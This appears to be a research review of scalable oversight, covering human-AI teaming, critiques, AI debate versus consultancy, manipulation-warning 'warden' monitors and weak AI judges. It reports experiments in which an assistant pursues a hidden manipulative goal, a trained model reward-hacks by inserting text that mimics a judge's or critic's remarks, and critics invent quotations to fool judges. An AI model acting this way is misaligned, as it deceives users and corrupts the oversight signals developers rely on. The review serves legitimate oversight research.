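Even on the chosen tasks, the combinations were far less accurate than a perfect rule for choosing between person and model would have been. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups, which varied in the dataset, the measure of confidence, how they adjusted that measure, and which people and model they paired. For each set-up, they used whichever choosing rule did best on the test items, which biases the results upward. The combinations were still, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the person and the model alone. Across all test items, the best combination scored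 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect rule.

The main difficulty is that confidence was a weak guide to who was right. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet answers, one right and one wrong, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time (50% would be chance). For people, whose confidence was measured by how far the three raters agreed, the figure was 64%. Confidence is no help when a model makes the same mistake every time. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so one rule kept the model's answer in 39 cases where people had correctly refused.

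The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using patterns from Xu's study. On average, this did no better than always using the AI. On robot safety and the two deception datasets, this method and the rule based on repeated answers both missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, only 3 to 4% of the available corrections were missed by both.

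Suggested answers are also less valuable when people are combined with a model. The system often uses the model's answer anyway when it is right, so it gains little from people agreeing with it, but it needs someone to disagree when the model is wrong. After Shi and colleagues applied a simple confidence rule, most of the benefit of assistance disappeared on items the model got right. On items it got wrong, the system was still 7.2 points less accurate when people saw candidate answers than when they worked unaided. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance.

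### What this suggests for the design of critiques

None of these four studies tested critiques. A hallucinated flaw leads a judge to reject a sound answer, rather than accept a wrong one as a bad suggestion does. But if a critic finds no flaw in a wrong answer, the judge may take its silence as approval and accept the answer.

A critique usually contains both evidence and a verdict. For the file-opening function described earlier, the verdict could be that the path check is insecure and the problem is severe. As evidence, the critique could quote the check, give the path of a file in a second directory with a similar name, and show that the function opened it. A judge given only the evidence would have to decide whether this breaks the rule in the task.

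The results from Si and Jain favour the second version, which gives evidence without a verdict, but both studies concerned factual claims that people could compare with a source. Neither tested it on code, mathematics or deceptive behaviour. It may also take more time, as Si's passages did, and some flaws are hard to present this way. If a proof leaves out a necessary step, the critic has no line to quote and has to say what is missing.

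It may also help to have people commit to a judgement before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that asking for an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues propose this for oversight, along with showing evidence first, but they did not test either. They recommend trying both on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a system that uses confidence to decide what people review would never send them those answers.

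Making a quick first guess may not be enough to protect people from an assistant's mistakes. The freelancers in Recchia's study made a first estimate and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although the study had no comparison group that skipped the estimate. A stronger safeguard would be to let people finish their own check before they see the critique, but this could also lead them to dismiss a correct critique because they have already made up their minds.

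An experiment could test both choices at once by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups. Two groups would see critiques with a verdict, and two would see only the evidence. In each pair, one group would judge the answer before seeing this material. Some critiques would need to be false, and some flawed answers would need to have no critique. The researchers could then report separately how often critiques led reviewers to correct wrong judgements, how often they led reviewers to abandon right ones, and how often reviewers caught a flaw that the critic had missed.

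## Does a second AI arguing the other side help a human judge?

A person who consults one AI has to notice on their own what it has left out. In a debate, a second AI wins only if the judge rejects the first one's answer, so it has a reason to point out what the first one omitted. Two experiments in 2022 found that hearing both sides did not help human judges. Later experiments found that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser, but in those experiments the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

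### Why a lie might be harder to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, models trained this way should learn to be honest in order to win.

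In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether this last point is right, without comparing every destination. The debate stays short because the debaters follow a single line of argument. The judge can ignore other lines of argument only if both debaters are good enough to have picked the one that matters.

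Another of their examples, with smaller numbers, shows how little the judge may need to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 180 primes among the first 1,024 whole numbers, when there are really 172. She has to say how many are in the lower half and how many in the upper. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

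In the complexity theory analogy described earlier, a single critique extends training one level beyond NP, and each further round adds another level. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stress that this assumes perfect debaters, and that only experiments can show whether the claim about lying holds for human judges.

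### A debate about a story the judge can't see

Most of the experiments with people use questions about short stories. In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a talking alien spaceship has captured a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. Both sides argue that it wants to deliver the passengers unharmed, but one says to its masters and the other says to bounty hunters.

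The first side quotes the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The second side quotes the same plea and says that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. In the next turn, the second side quotes a passage comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare as evidence of a trap. The first side quotes the ship saying, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

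The judges in that study could look at the story for a few minutes, but judges in later experiments never saw it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore had a program check each quotation against the story and told judges to trust only the quotations it verified. Kenton's team later had a program check quotations too.

A judge can work out the answer from these quotations without seeing the story. The ship's statement about its masters is genuine and fits the first answer better. No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but the second side could disprove that claim by quoting one mention, and it doesn't. An opponent's failure to refute a claim is therefore evidence for it. But verifying quotations doesn't prevent debaters from choosing misleading ones. The line about rabbits is also genuine,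 but it shows only that there is a trap, not who set it.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. Each argument came with up to three short passages from the story. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. The workers could always open the story. Depending on the condition, they also saw the passages, both the passages and the arguments, or neither.

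Workers did worst with only the story and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help. Parrish and colleagues suggested this might be because the writers worked independently, so neither argument pointed out flaws in the other.

The two-turn experiment tested this explanation by adding counter-arguments from ten professional writers. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a trial run. They had five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer.

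| Judges saw the story and | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected passages | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passages, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The small difference could be due to chance. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to decline if unsure, the arguments again made no clear difference. Poor writing does not obviously explain the result, since two raters scored a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

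### Two experiments that found a benefit

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, they introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser defends a randomly assigned answer.

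Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. Judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Some of the judges' other mistakes look avoidable, such as ending a debate after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

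Accuracy doesn't capture how badly confident mistakes can hurt. Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. One who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, even without any penalty for continuing. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 in consultancies with people. On this measure, they would have done better to stop immediately and admit that they didn't know than to question a consultant.

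The evidence for the ten-point difference in accuracy is moderate. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the calculation treats every session as independent even though the same judges and stories appear repeatedly. The team also began the consultancies months after the debates, and the participants changed over that time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, debate's advantage disappeared. Human judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at convincing judges of wrong answers, as they were right 87% of the time when its assigned answer was wrong, compared with 74% when that answer was right.

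Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 arguments for each turn and having another copy of the model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Each side had three rounds, and a limit of 900 words per transcript kept debates and consultancies about the same length. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on their explanations and how much they agreed with each other, not their accuracy. These judges made 953 judgements in the final test, without learning whether they were correct.

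| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan) | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate than the model judge with either method. They were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters. Their confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that people who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

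### What could explain the change?

The number of turns is an unlikely explanation. The second experiment in 2022 included counter-arguments and still found no benefit. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds for model judges, the judges did best after one or two. People might make better use of a long debate, but the study did not vary the number of rounds for them.

Verified quotations matter, but they can't explain the change either, because the judges in 2022 also had genuine passages from the story. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did worse when debaters could only make arguments and not quote the story, because this made it easier to lie.

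AI debate probably worked in 2024 and not in 2023 because the debaters were more skilful. Michael told Quanta Magazine that models had become good enough at debating for results to appear. Khan and colleagues found that the more persuasive a model was overall, the greater its advantage when it argued for the right answer. But skill explains the change from 2022 to 2023 less well, since the earlier arguments also came from capable writers.

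The choice of comparison group better explains why the results differ. In 2022, Parrish's team compared judges who saw passages and arguments with judges who saw only the same passages. Judges in the second experiment could also read part of the story, and even without arguments they were right on about 81% of the questions they answered. Neither of the later experiments gave people the passages without the arguments. Khan's 28-point gain over people with no help therefore includes everything the judges learned from the quotations. The 10-point gain over consultancy shows the benefit of hearing two advisers who choose opposing quotations instead of one adviser.

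Khan and colleagues made something close to Parrish's comparison, using model judges. These judges were much more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together. The arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one. So the results from 2022 and 2024 may not conflict. Most of the benefit may come from making two opponents search the text for evidence, with the arguments adding little or even doing harm. Jain's fact-checking study also suggests this, since people did best with selected quotations and no verdict. An experiment could test this by showing some human judges only the quotations from a debate.

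### When the judge already has an opinion

People rarely have opinions about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate also helps people with strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

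| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most, because they ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

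Debate seems to have helped partly by making people less likely to abandon correct verdicts. Among people with mainstream views, a correct verdict changed to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Debate also made confidence more accurate, although not by much in absolute terms. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

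### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Consultancy may be easy to beat because it penalises judges for trusting their adviser. None of the experiments in this section tested human judges with open consultancy, the harder comparison that Kenton and colleagues used.

The results from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions where it was right, and in about 63% where it was wrong. If an open consultant had been right with probability q, and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been

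0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q).

With open consultancy, judges would have been right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate, if the model were right about 70% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 79%, but they could have scored 90% by always agreeing with it. Khan's experiment raises the same problem. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people who judged debates without reading the story. If people could trust the model to answer honestly, they wouldn't need the debate.

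The argument for consultancy is that people may not be able to trust the model. Michael and colleagues, like Kenton's team, meant it to represent RLHF gone wrong. When nobody can check the answers, people don't know q, and they can't tell whether a model that answers practice questions honestly will also be honest on the important ones.

A further argument concerns what the judge's verdicts would teach a model in training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that comparing judges' accuracy with consultancy is the wrong test for this purpose, and proposes a measure based on differences in the scores that the AI agents earn. In the simplest case, where an agent scores 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, the two approaches turn out to agree. Let a be how often judges accept a right answer and b how often they accept a wrong one. With equal numbers of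 each, the advantage of being right is

a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1.

In Rahman's experiment, the advantage of being right was about 21 points in consultancy (84% against 63%) and 40 points in debate (70% against 30%). A model trained on the debate verdicts would have a stronger incentive to be right than one trained on the consultancy verdicts. Consultancy is therefore a poor measure of how well people judge an ordinary assistant, but a more reasonable measure of how strongly their verdicts would reward a model for being right.

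The trend as models become more persuasive may also matter more than a single comparison. With model judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with debate and fell from 80% to 74% with consultancy, though either change could be due to chance.

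*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave a lone AI adviser less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. When people were unsure of the answer, language models were equally persuasive whether they argued for something true or false. The study suggests that the truth's advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. It did not test whether an opposing AI would restore that advantage, but its results support the concern that a judge can't rely on a single persuasive adviser.

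### A second AI that warns the user

A second AI can also help without arguing for an answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a model that watches a conversation between a person and an AI assistant. After each message from the assistant, this "warden" either stays silent or privately warns the person about possible manipulation. It can't block or talk to the assistant.

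The study had 120 participants, and the researchers registered its hypotheses and methods in advance. Each participant made four decisions with an assistant's help. They chose a job candidate, decided which files a coding agent could read and change, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash.

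| | Without warden | With warden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the assistant's hidden goal | 65.4% | 30.4% |

The warden reduced the assistant's success by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business strategy. For hiring, the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance. The effect was smaller in simulations where language models played the users. The assistant's success rate fell from 34.7% to 12.3% in these simulations, but the simulated users were also less easily manipulated to begin with.

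The study had no group without an assistant, so some of the 65.4% might have made the same choice without being manipulated. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people with and without a warden. When the assistant was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the decision the assistant was helping them towards by only 8.6 points, so it didn't just make people reject everything.

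Even this smaller cost could matter, because most assistants are probably honest. If m is the share of conversations in which the assistant has a hidden goal, and every decision matters equally, the warden does more good than harm when

35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m),

which means when m is more than about 20%. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would prevent 0.35 bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoil about 8.5 good ones.

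The stakes are rarely equal, however, and some of the apparent harm was mild. When the warden made people wary of giving an honest coding agent access to a folder, they usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading particular files. People with an honest business adviser chose the better strategy more often when they also had a warden. The harm was clearer in hiring and investment. In hiring, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. In investment, it treated honest advice about the best average return as suspicious, and for people already inclined to avoid risk, this reinforced their caution.

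## Do AI critiques help an AI judge weaker than the model it judges?

A critique can make a weaker AI judge much more accurate, but often makes no difference. In the most direct tests, from 2026, critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Another experiment that year used a judge's verdicts to train a model. Adding a critic raised the model's best accuracy by about two percentage points and kept the model from getting worse as training went on.

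### Why use a model as the judge?

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Khan's team had fewer than a thousand for its final test, while Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 study. With that many calls, researchers can change the judge, the task or the number of rounds one at a time. They can also give a model the same question in every condition, because it doesn't remember earlier attempts. If the questions have known answers, a program can score the verdicts.

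These trials can't show how people would respond. In Khan's experiment, people judged debates more accurately than GPT-4 Turbo did. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured an answer because of where it came in the order, especially in debates. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than weigh two sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) add that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data. A person judging a far more capable AI might fail in different ways.

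A weak model can also be the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a person. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores the answers that developers use to train another model. The judge could well be an older, weaker model than the one being trained, in which case experiments with weak AI judges test the setup developers would use.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early test, with four models as judges. They measured only the accuracy of verdicts and did not train any models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on all three types of task, but debate compared less favourably with giving the judge no help.

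| Type of task | Examples | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | Stories, Wikipedia articles | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Nothing hidden | School maths, formal logic, hard science questions | Small gain, no clear gain or a loss, depending on the judge |
| Questions with images | College exam questions | No clear difference |

The middle row is closest to the real problem, in which the judge can see everything but may not be able to follow it. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Debate therefore clearly helped only when it gave the judge information about a text the judge couldn't see.

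Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges caught many more of the model's wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. Each percentage point that judges lost on its right answers would therefore cancel

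0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25

points gained on its wrong ones. On these tasks, open debate gave the strongest judge about the same overall accuracy as open consultancy, and made weaker judges less accurate. Still, catching wrong answers may be worth more than the average suggests. If the verdicts are going to train a model, accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

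The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and the judge itself had made a logical error in 11 of these. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge didn't use it.

### An answer, one critique and a verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested newer models on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A second copy, the critic, read it and could agree or disagree. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model from the same developer decided whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic present.

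The tasks were 976 programming-competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For answers the judge accepts, let p be the share that are right, and let r be the share of all right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score is then

2 × p × r / (p + r).

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for rejected answers. It is low for judges that always give the same verdict. A judge that accepted every puzzle answer from Opus 4.6 would be right 61% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.38.

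Debate beat open consultancy for three of the five model pairings, by 0.14 to 0.16 in macro-F1, and made no clear difference for the other two. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added olympiad-style maths and reported gains for five of eight combinations of models and task. They also give results for two shorter formats, one in which the judge sees only the answer and one in which it also sees the critic's first message.

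| Task and models (stronger / judge) | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
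| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The first two columns show most directly whether a critique helps. One critique raised the score by 14 to 19 points in three rows and by 7 in a fourth, and changed it little in the others. The gpt-oss models on maths count as a success for debate over consultancy, but only because consultancy made their judge worse. The judge did as well seeing only the answer as it did with debate. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that hearing the proposer defend itself at length led judges to accept many more wrong answers.

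The later rounds of debate added little. In the original study's three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique in 94 to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the one consultant with two independent ones did not close the gap with debate. The benefit apparently came from having the answer checked rather than from giving the judge more to read.

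The judges improved mostly at rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. These verdicts could be used as training labels, but the researchers did not train a model on them.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. If half the answers are right, a judge who randomly accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one who randomly accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models on code. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 percentage points for that pairing and by about 11 for both pairings on puzzles.

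The 14-point figure for code still seems too high. With a simpler instruction to the judge, consultancy did better and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points, which the original study treats as the safer estimate. According to an earlier version of the post, the first instruction urged the judge to be sceptical, which mostly made it reject more correct answers.

### Two checks before relying on a critic

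All five pairings in the original study had a critic that was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone doesn't predict success. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two other conditions: the critic's own verdicts must be more accurate than those of a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

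In one example from Elasky and colleagues, the task was to build a tree of n connected points whose branches have sizes adding up to a given number s. The proposer's program refused a request only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge read that the limit was wrong, worked out the limit for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. It rejected the program because the program would have tried to build this tree, even though the smallest possible total for three points is 5.

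In another example, a gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the code treated 0 as a special case, but the code had no such case and printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Transcript reviews suggest that this second kind of failure was common in the unsuccessful pairings. The table shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

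| Models (stronger / judge) | Full consultancy | Full debate | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the last two pairings, the critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking instead of guiding it. But the critics in those pairings were also no better than their judges at classifying answers. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the study doesn't show which one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

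Even the successful judges may have added little. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge for the larger Qwen model also did much worse when the critic was wrong, as did the judges in the two unsuccessful pairings. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder anyway, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were likely "just rubber stamping". If so, the critic's verdict could be used as the label without a judge. That would be acceptable only if one trusted the critic, and this experiment gave the critic no incentive to mislead. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also made this point, saying that oversight research needs to test critics that argue against the answer whether or not it is right.

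The two checks are practical because they need only a modest set of answers with known labels. But people may be unable to label answers for the tasks where oversight matters most. A developer would then have to run the checks on easier tasks and hope the results carried over.

A critique can help a judge even when it is much weaker than the model it judges. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet as the judge it gained 18 points from one critique. The critic needs to know something the judge doesn't. But there is evidence that the gap in ability can grow too wide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker system successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. For a given gap in skill, debate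 had the highest success rate, but in all four games the weaker system succeeded less often as the stronger one improved. These success rates count games won and don't measure gains in the accuracy of verdicts.

### Weak critics for a strong model

A weak model might also write the critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critique could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. Nobody judged the result during this process, so any gain was in the strong model's answers.

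| Task | First answer | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition maths | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The maths gain is two more problems out of 60. The gain on instructions is much larger, but the critiques may not have caused most of it. Jin and colleagues also had the strong model revise its answers using the worst critiques they could find, preferably ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They gave the model 16 attempts at each item and counted an item as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of the instruction items without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the worst critiques. A second try seems to have helped almost regardless of what the critique contained. The study did not test revision without any critique, which would be a fairer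 baseline.

On the science questions, which were harder, the quality of the critiques did matter. The model solved 83.8% without revision, 90.4% with ordinary critiques and 83.3% with the worst ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
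2. The strong model revises each answer. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. A frozen copy of the strong model sees the question, the critique and the original answer. At each word of the answer, it estimates how likely every possible next word is.
4. The strong model makes the same estimates without seeing the critique, and training moves its estimates closer to those of the copy.

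If the critique is that a condition is missing, the copy that has read the critique will give less weight to words that lead too quickly to a conclusion and more to words that check the condition. The trained model learns to make the same shift without seeing the critique. After each round, it writes new answers with different mistakes for the critic to comment on.

| Average accuracy | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
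|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Science | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

These gains are in the trained model, which answers without help. The gain on instructions lasted, but most of the gain on science had disappeared by the end. The best science result is the highest of ten measurements on the same 121 questions, so it is probably due in part to luck.

Jin and colleagues contrast their method with using the weak model to label answers or write its own. The argument for critiques is that a critic doesn't have to know the solution. In the maths experiment before training, the weak model was right on 40% of problems, so its answers would have been poor training data for a model that was right on 72%. Its critiques still did no harm on average. But the study reports no model trained on the weak model's labels for the same questions, so it doesn't show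 that critiques are a better use of a weak model than labels.

The training method also filters critiques by whether the revised answers are correct, but a developer who knows which answers are correct could reward them directly. The result shows that weak critiques can contain something worth learning, but not yet how to find the good ones without an answer key.

### Training a model against a judge

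McAleese's team had to assume that catching more errors would lead to a better model. Later work has begun to test this by training models with debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first increase in a judge's accuracy from training models to debate, after an earlier attempt found no significant effect. Each debater defended one of two possible answers to a QuALITY question, and half the time it was assigned the wrong one. The gain was in the judge's verdicts, not in the model's ability to answer questions by itself.

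Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured that ability. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition maths, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simplest arrangement, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third arrangement that rewarded correct answers directly.

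| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key, since

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The results after the peak may matter more. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. The model learned to insert remarks that looked as if the judge or a critic had written them. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. With a critic, these tricks did not become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so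 a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer.

The critic also learned tricks. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also objected to ambiguous wording in the problem. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. The main experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, a critic will by default learn to fool the judge.

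When they weakened the judge further, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Allowing the solver to reply made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, probably because their critic was not rewarded for lying, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

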